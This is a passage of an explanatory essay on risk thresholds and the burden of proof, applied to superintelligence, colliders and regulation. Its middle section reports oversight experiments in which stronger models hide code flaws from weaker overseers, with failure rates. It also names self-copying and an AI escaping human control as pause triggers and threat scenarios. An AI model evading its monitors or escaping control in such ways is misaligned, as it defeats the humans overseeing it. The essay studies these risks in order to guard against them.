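| What a doubling of income adds to wellbeing | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
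|---|---|---|
| The same as the last doubling | 36% | 59% |
| Half as much | 5% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 2% | 27% |

In the middle row, even infinite wealth tomorrow would justify a risk of only 7%. Longer life would justify a much higher risk, because extra years do not lose their value to people the way extra money does. Jones's and Bostrom's conclusions therefore both depend on a medical forecast that nobody can check.

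In a 2025 paper, Jones also considered how much to spend on reducing the danger. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. Even if safety research removed only a small part of the risk, that value would justify spending far more on it than anyone does.

### Who counts, and what else is possible

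Bostrom says that his calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Including them can reverse the answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if all future lives count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity could last for a billion years, one percent of that future is 10 million years. Anyone who gives even a little weight to such a future will want to wait until safety stops improving noticeably.

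Many supporters of the October statement would also reject the choice between superintelligence and today's medicine. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants AI tools for science and medicine without a race to build machines that replace people. Such tools would change the baseline against which superintelligence is compared, and how much this lowers the acceptable risk depends on how good they are. If they could safely deliver the same 1,400-year lives 20 years later, the acceptable risk of building superintelligence now would fall from 97% to 38%. If they only doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, it would still be 94%.

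Averages also obscure how the risk people have reason to consent to varies with age. At a 3% discount rate, an 80-year-old with nine years left would gain from superintelligence at any risk up to about 78%, while a child with 75 years left should accept no more than about 29%. A policy based on the average would impose a risk on children that is better suited to older people.

On Bostrom's figures, a good outcome adds 1,360 years to the average life and a bad one takes away 40, so Saunders's tenfold margin of expected gain over expected loss is met at any risk up to 77%. Saunders would be unlikely to accept such a risk, since he thinks even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom was probably too high for the first atomic bomb test. A required ratio of gains to losses protects people only after they have agreed on whose lives to count and how good the evidence for the gains must be.

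### The Compton constant

All these calculations need an estimate of p. In May 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate one and publish it before building superintelligence. He defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that people lose control of an all-powerful AI, and named it after Arthur Compton's reported limit for the first atomic bomb test. His own estimate was above 90%. He told the *Guardian* that it was not enough for companies to feel good about their chances. He hoped that if several companies arrived at similar figures, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

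Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tried to measure part of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They set weaker AI models to oversee stronger ones in four games. In one, the stronger model tried to hide a security flaw in a program and the weaker one tried to find it. The team gave the models ratings like those of chess players and worked out how often oversight would succeed as the gap grew. It also calculated the best way to build a chain in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 91%. When the system at the top of the chain was 400 points stronger than the first overseer, oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% in the other three.

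These results are a good reason to doubt that weak systems can supervise strong ones, but the probability of losing control depends on more than the failure rate in a game. It also depends on whether the stronger system would try to escape and whether people could stop it another way. If oversight fails 90% of the time and nothing else would stop the system, the risk is 9% when the chance of it trying is 1 in 10, and 0.09% when the chance is 1 in 1,000. The experiments measured only how often oversight fails, because researchers told the models to play the adversary.

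A company that wants to build superintelligence also has an incentive to estimate a low risk. Agreement between companies would provide little reassurance, because they use similar methods and could make the same mistake. And as with the colliders, the chance that the argument is wrong would be much larger than a very small estimate of the risk.

High estimates are more useful than low ones. If a company using its own preferred assumptions arrived at 20%, then even if the true figure were twenty times lower, it would be 1%, ten times the level that Saunders considers too high. A Compton constant could therefore give a government good reason to stop a project long before it could justify approving one.

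### Pauses with stated conditions

A conditional pause avoids having to decide now whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Development continues until a model reaches a stated level of danger, then stops until the developer has shown that the danger is under control. For example, testers might list the steps a model would need to complete to copy itself to other computers and keep running there, and call a halt when a model can reliably complete 80% of them.

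Pausing later lets safety researchers study the powerful models that worry them, instead of guessing from weaker ones. A conditional pause can also win broad support, for the same reason as the companies' if-then commitments. The main objection is that testers may not notice when models become dangerous. A government can reduce that risk by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, though this will cause some false alarms.

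Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might work inside a government project. Teams would have to report a worrying ability well before it reached the level that triggers a pause. Any technician could stop a training run immediately, as any worker can on a Toyota production line, but a longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people. Training would restart only after the board had accepted a safety case. The project would also pause if it became clear that nobody could develop reliable tests in time. A single project could apply these rules without fear that a domestic rival would overtake it, although foreign competitors would remain.

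Saunders wants developers in a race to write down in advance when they would drop out, for instance once their lead is large enough or their rival has become less dangerous. He also thinks they should check how close the race is. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but it continued after it was clear that he would not.

Pauses also have a practical time limit. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, partly because computing power and knowledge may keep accumulating while development is stopped. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion at the start of a pause would cost about $4 million after five years, which thousands of organisations could afford. A government that expects to wait five years for a convincing safety case would therefore also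 need to control advanced chips and perhaps some research. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes starting work early on ways to verify an international agreement, including controls built into the chips.

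## Who should have to prove what, and how confidently

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build it. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued for decades about when such a burden makes sense, usually in debates about the precautionary principle. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different versions of the principle in mind.

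### Three versions of precaution

The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted at the Earth Summit in 1992. The declaration says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Few scholars object to this version, which permits action on incomplete evidence and does not mention who has to prove anything.

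The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent but sets no standard of proof. Unlike the Rio Declaration, it does not mention costs or require the threat to be serious or irreversible.

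The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, identifies a "super-strong" version of the precautionary principle that does set a standard. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate committee that governments should prevent a risky activity until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, this requires certainty, so the burden of proof can never be met.

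### Sunstein's paralysis argument

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts the weak version and attacks a strong one. As he defines it, the strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. His argument against it can be set out in four premises:

1. Nobody may take a step that carries a possible risk unless its proponent proves it safe.
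2. Regulating is a step, and so is leaving things alone.
3. In most disputed cases, each of these steps carries a possible risk.
4. Nobody can prove that any of them is safe.

The precautionary principle therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein wrote that it should be rejected because it "leads in no direction at all".

Most of his evidence supports the third premise. A regulation can deprive people of a benefit, as when patients die waiting for a drug. It can also push people towards something worse. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead to more burning of coal. Regulation also costs money, and people with less money tend to die younger.

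Sunstein uses a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water as an example of a rule that could do harm through its cost and by pushing people towards something worse. In 2001 the government was deciding whether to cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. On the worst assumptions, arsenic was killing more than 100 people a year under the old limit, but the new one might save as few as six. It would cost over $200 million a year. Researchers have estimated that society loses one life for every $7 million to $50 million it spends on regulation, and one of the more careful studies put the figure at $15 million. The new limit might therefore cause between 4 and 29 deaths a year through lost income alone. It might also lead some households to switch to private wells, which can contain more arsenic than the public supply.

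The link between regulatory spending and deaths is disputed, and Sunstein does not insist on any of these numbers. His argument requires only that such spending might cause deaths, because the principle as he defines it requires only a possible risk. He thinks the principle seems helpful only when people focus on one danger and overlook the others. They tend to do this because losses trouble them more than missed gains, vivid dangers come to mind first, and they assume that nature is benign.

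### Sachs's defence

Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, rejects the first premise. He thinks Sunstein based his definition on the most extreme statements anyone had made. In Sachs's version, the government presumes it should regulate a product or activity that poses a serious threat, and the proponent can overcome that presumption with evidence. A legislature decides beforehand what the proponent must show. It might require proof that there is no substantial risk, that the benefits outweigh the harm, or that a factory meets a list of safety standards. In the meantime, the government can impose something milder than a ban, such as a warning label.

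Sachs points out that American law already works this way in many areas. Companies cannot sell a new drug or pesticide until a regulator has approved it, and nobody can practise medicine without a licence. Licensing also harms some people by limiting the supply of doctors. When Sachs was writing, poorly served areas needed 16,643 more primary care doctors, according to official figures. Even so, all 50 states require a licence, and legislators had no trouble deciding that this was the more cautious choice. Governments can also make exceptions to a restriction where it creates risks of its own. The treaty that banned the pesticide DDT lets countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

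His best argument is that the burden of proof affects whether companies test their products. Under the old American chemicals law, the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous. Testing could give officials a reason to restrict a product, and a manufacturer that ran no tests had nothing to disclose. In 2011 basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered commerce. The European Union's rules reverse the incentive, because a company that makes or imports more than ten tonnes of a chemical must submit safety data before selling it.

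This argument still holds if officials use the approval rule. An official who has a probability of harm and a loss ratio can compare the two options directly, without a rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. But someone still has to pay for the study that estimates the probability, and the company is usually the better choice, since it knows the product and will profit from it.

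Sunstein has shown that a duty to avoid every possible risk cannot guide anyone. That duty fails because it has no threshold, so it does not follow that shifting the burden of proof paralyses regulators. Sachs has shown that a shifted burden can work when a legislature sets a standard that evidence can meet. His version of the principle does not guarantee such a standard, since he leaves the choice to the legislature, and Congress has written at least one standard, the Delaney Clause, that no evidence about the size of a risk could satisfy. He also concedes that strong precaution will sometimes restrict things too early, and that it would be wrong to apply it to every danger.

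Others might reject Sunstein's second premise, that leaving things alone counts as a step. Many people judge harm they cause by acting more harshly than the same harm they allow by doing nothing. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, call this omission bias and think it helps explain why people apply the principle so unevenly. The law often makes the same distinction. In common-law countries a company can be liable for injuries its vaccine causes, but not for a disease it could have prevented by developing a vaccine. The distinction may be reasonable for a company, which has no general duty to rescue strangers, but it is harder to defend for a regulator whose job is to protect the public from both disease and bad vaccines.

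### Which mistake statisticians guard against

A statistical convention can also create a burden of proof. Researchers who study a suspected hazard normally start by assuming that it has no effect, and they reject that assumption only if the data would be surprising if it were true. The usual 5% significance level limits how often they raise a false alarm, but not how often they miss a real danger.

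The environmental economist Talbot Page objected to this convention in 1978 because it guards against the less serious mistake. For many toxic chemicals, he argued, wrongly deciding that the chemical is harmless is far worse than wrongly deciding that it is dangerous, since a false alarm loses only some modest benefits.

Suppose a chemical raises the yearly rate of a disease from 100 cases per 100,000 people to 120. Researchers compare 100,000 exposed people with 100,000 others. The expected difference is 20 cases, but chance alone makes it vary by about √220, or 15. At the 5% significance level, they would miss the effect about 62% of the time and report no significant increase. If 10 million people are exposed, the chemical causes 2,000 extra cases a year.

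Page's criticism is correct for a hazard like this, but the convention does not always favour industry. In a drug trial, a finding of "no effect" hurts the company when the question is whether the drug works, and helps it when the question is whether the drug has a side effect. Within a single trial, the same 5% level can therefore make it hard to show a benefit and easy to miss a harm. Page's claim about costs also has exceptions, because the benefits of a vaccine or a brake lining may be large.

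In *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar David Adelman proposes a remedy called equivalence testing. Researchers start from the opposite assumption, that the harm is at least as large as a stated margin, and the product passes only if the data would be surprising if that were true. The table shows how often a completely harmless chemical would pass in the example above.

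| Margin, in extra cases per 100,000 | 100,000 people in each group | 1 million people in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 68% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 17% | 72% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |

A bigger study gives a harmless product a better chance of passing when the margin is 30 or 10. The margin of zero in the last row is the statistical version of demanding zero risk, and under it a harmless product passes only by luck, however many people take part.

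### When the costs outweigh the evidence

Equivalence testing changes who has to prove what, but it usually keeps the 5% significance level. Kaivanto and Kwon would let that level vary with how serious each kind of mistake would be. They use signal detection theory, which grew out of the problem of telling aircraft from noise on radar screens.

The best cut-off comes from the formula that Montazerhodjat and Lo used for drug trials. A regulator restricts an activity if its score in a study is above

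x = d/2 + ln(K)/d,

where K is the expected cost of restricting a harmless activity divided by the expected cost of allowing a harmful one. Harmless activities score zero on average and harmful ones score d, measured in standard deviations, so a larger d means a study that is better at telling the two apart.

For example, suppose the odds are 10 to 1 that the activity is harmless, but missing a real harm would be 100 times as bad as a needless restriction. Then K is 10/100, or 0.1.

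| Quality of the study (d) | Cut-off | Harmless activities allowed | Harmful activities allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 2 | −0.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 | −1.80 | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | −4.36 | 1 in 150,000 | Fewer than 1 in a million |

A good study lets the regulator allow most harmless activities, but with a poor one the best policy is to restrict almost everything, because the study is unlikely to produce a reassuring enough result. Kaivanto and Kwon see the weak precautionary principle as a rough way of reaching the same decision when officials need to know whether to act but scientists report only whether a result passes a fixed 5% test.

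In 2015 they said that sufficiently lopsided costs could justify acting whatever the evidence showed. Kaivanto is more careful in a 2025 paper, noting that as long as the costs are finite, the cut-off is finite too, so some result could in principle change the decision. A regulator must therefore decide how unlikely such a result has to be before ignoring it. Kaivanto's illustration uses a chance of about 0.3%. In the example above, any study with a d below about 0.7 would have a smaller chance than that of changing the decision.

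This argument supports a ban that present evidence cannot lift, but only while the evidence stays poor. If researchers find a way to raise d from 0.5 to 3, most harmless activities will pass. A government that relies on this argument should say what kind of study would be good enough.

The same reasoning can support going ahead despite the evidence. If a missed harm is only as bad as a needless restriction, K becomes 10, and a regulator relying on a study with a d of 0.5 would stop a harmful activity about once in 150,000 cases. Kaivanto regards this as the counterpart of precaution, a weak form of the "innovation principle" that some business groups have promoted in Europe. He argues that one regulator can follow both principles, restricting when K is very small, permitting when it is very large, and watching and waiting in between.

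For AI, Kaivanto thinks "regulatory sandboxes" belong in the middle zone. In a sandbox, a company tries out a product for a limited time and on a limited scale while the regulator watches. Britain's medicines regulator has run one since 2024 for AI used as a medical device. The limits keep the damage from a mistake small, and both sides learn from the trial what the real losses are likely to be.

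Kaivanto doubts that this can work for general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses or, therefore, estimate how much harm wrongly approving one would do. Developers partly get around the problem by considering one kind of harm at a time, such as biological weapons, but this misses harms nobody has thought of. He also admits that interest groups will dispute every number in the formula. People who don't trust the scientists will treat d as zero, so the evidence will no longer affect the result and each group will rely on its own view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Some will then want to shut AI down and others will want no restrictions at all.

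### Reasons to name the threshold first

Setting a threshold in advance cannot make people agree about costs, but it makes the disagreement harder for either side to exploit. Suppose a safe measure has a 90% chance of passing any one test. If its opponents can demand another test each time it passes, it has less than an even chance of passing seven in a row. Promoters can likewise retest an unsafe measure until it passes. If it has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Stating the threshold and the number of tests beforehand prevents both tactics.

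The best objection to fixing a rule in advance is that people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds after seeing results. The FDA turned down the cancer drug Provenge partly because the company had not named survival as its main outcome, although patients who took it had lived longer. A fixed rule will occasionally lead to a refusal like that. Its defenders can accept this because the rule also keeps out the many useless drugs that would look good on some outcome or other. They can also specify in advance which kinds of unexpected results would justify reopening the decision.

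Naming a threshold also exposes the value judgement. When the Brookhaven physicists called a margin of error "comfortable", outsiders had no figure to dispute until Kent converted it into expected deaths. His proposal to agree on limits before anyone designs an experiment would have started that argument earlier. However, much of the judgement can be in the estimate instead, where it is harder to see. The EPA counted only 13 years of lives saved by its asbestos ban, and that choice affected the result at least as much as any threshold would have. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for America's nuclear regulator, warned that facts and values are hard to separate, and that whoever defines the problem can largely control the answer. A useful threshold therefore needs rules about which harms to count and over what period.

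Finally, researchers know what to measure when a threshold is set in advance. Once the FDA had set a minimum efficacy for Covid-19 vaccines, companies could work out how many cases of illness their trials needed. But companies may also learn how to pass a test without making their products safe. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. The cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. The limit was sound, and researchers caught the company by testing cars in ordinary driving. Regulators can publish the threshold but keep some of the tests secret, and they can continue measuring after approval.

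### Reasons not to

Fischhoff and his co-authors raise the more basic objection that people accept options rather than risks, so no level of risk is acceptable in itself.

Suppose one vaccine prevents 50 deaths per 100,000 people and causes 2, while another prevents 5 and causes 1. A limit of 1 vaccine-caused death per 100,000 would allow the second vaccine, which saves a net 4 lives, and exclude the first, which saves a net 48. Most people would rightly want the first vaccine.

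The objection is decisive against a single threshold for everything, such as one in a million, but has less force against a threshold tied to the benefit of a particular measure. If a health ministry allows a vaccine to cause at most a tenth of the deaths it prevents, the limit is 5 per 100,000 for the first vaccine and 0.5 for the second, and only the first passes. But somebody must then estimate the benefit before setting the limit, and a promoter can obtain a looser limit by promising a larger benefit. The limit must also change when a better option appears, as it did for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine once others were plentiful.

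Fischhoff later added that nobody should decide what is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed. A threshold based on net lives saved does not account for those views, so a measure that saves ten strangers by killing one person who would have refused it can still meet the threshold.

Other critics worry about false precision, because a limit of one in a million looks scientific even when the estimate being compared with it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The limits on risk that the Brookhaven physicists inferred from the Moon's survival ranged from very low to none at all, and no threshold can settle a case like that. But an official who calls the risk "low" instead of giving numbers is just as uncertain and hides it. It is better to report the whole range and decide in advance what to do if the threshold falls inside it.

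The people who set the limits may also gain from them. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, and Stardust has proposed the safety limits for its own particles. An independent body could set the limits instead, but it would often know less than the company. In the meantime, a company's published limit is still useful because outsiders can criticise it and notice when it changes.

### Two tests for the person demanding proof

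An objector may name a clear threshold and still apply it unfairly. In a 2014 essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander warned against "isolated demands for rigor", strict standards that people apply only to conclusions they dislike. Each demand may sound reasonable alone, so detecting the unfairness requires checking what the same person accepts elsewhere.

The approval rule can make the comparison exact. Someone who requires 99% confidence before approving one measure is treating a wrongful approval as 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a loss ratio of 99. If they require only 50% for another measure, they are using a ratio of 1. The difference is justified if the first ratio really is 99 times the second, which may be true if, for instance, one wrongful approval would be permanent and the other would last a week. An objector who can't point to any such difference is probably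 using the standard to block a measure they already oppose. For example, someone who demands 95% confidence that solar geoengineering would reduce deaths from heat and cold would almost certainly have to reject emissions cuts by the same standard.

Someone who applies inconsistent standards may be too strict about one measure or too lenient about the other, and the inconsistency alone does not show which. Promoters can also abuse the accusation of inconsistency by using someone else's weak evidence to excuse their own.

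In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different check, the reversal test. It is meant to detect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are simply because they are that way. If someone says that both increasing and decreasing a quantity would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is about the best one.

Suppose a town's water naturally contains 0.3 milligrams of fluoride per litre, and the council refuses to raise this to 0.7 to prevent tooth decay because it is unsure about the side effects. If the council also wouldn't pay to lower the level to 0.1, it is assuming that the natural level happens to be about right.

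Bostrom and Ord mainly had human intelligence in mind, and they recognised that a person can sometimes answer the challenge posed by the reversal test. Evolution may have pushed a quantity towards a good level, or changing it may be expensive or carry risks that leaving it alone does not. For example, people who object both to cooling the planet by a degree and to warming it by a degree can say that farms and cities are built for the current climate. The test therefore places a burden of explanation on defenders of the status quo that they can meet.

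The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down, and switching on a collider has no obvious opposite. And it assumes that the status quo stays where it is, whereas the climate is warming and AI is improving whether or not anyone approves a new measure. In such cases a new measure is better compared with where things are heading, because a government that refuses to act will not preserve the present situation.

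### Trial and error

All these arguments assume that people can gather useful evidence before they decide, which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that people discover most dangers by using things, and that societies have become safer by trying new things, noticing the errors and correcting them. A rule that nobody may try anything until it is proven safe requires trials without errors. It prevents the learning that would have produced the proof and keeps older and often more dangerous technologies in use.

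Wildavsky thought people should prevent dangers they can predict well. For other dangers, he thought they would do better to build up wealth, knowledge and the general ability to recover, since these help even when nobody foresaw the danger. Waymo's experience supports him, because the company could not have shown how safe its driverless taxis were without carrying passengers on public roads.

The standard objection is that trial and error works only if people survive the error and can correct it. Suppose, for example, that a new technology has a one-in-three chance of being harmful and is worth 100 units if it is safe. Waiting a year reduces that value to 90 but allows time for a study that would reveal whether the technology is safe. If people start now and the technology is harmful, they lose 15 units if they can withdraw it after a year and 150 if they cannot. The table gives the expected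 value of each choice.

| Choice | If people can withdraw it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 62 | 17 |
| Study it for a year, then decide | 60 | 60 |

Trying the technology is slightly better than studying it when people can undo the mistake, as Wildavsky would expect, but waiting is far better when they can't, even though starting now still has a positive expected value. Economists call this advantage of waiting an option value. Kaivanto traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about building on wilderness, which people can't reverse if they later learn that the land was worth more untouched.

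There is no case for waiting if the study cannot provide the answer. The choice in the last column is then between starting, which has an expected value of 17, and never starting, which has a value of zero. People who still reject the gamble must think the harm is worse than 150 units or more likely than one in three. If the harm were 250, for example, starting would have an expected value of about −17, and refusing would be right for as long as nobody could learn more.

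Starting with a smaller trial often lets people learn from a mistake while they can still correct it. A city can begin with a few dozen driverless taxis, and a company can test a drug on 30 volunteers. Smaller trials would not offer this protection where a single failure could not be undone, such as a collider producing a strangelet that destroyed the Earth or an AI system escaping human control.

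Refusing permission can also cause irreversible harm, as when people die waiting for a medicine. But the survivors can see the mistake and approve the next medicine sooner, whereas nobody would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone.
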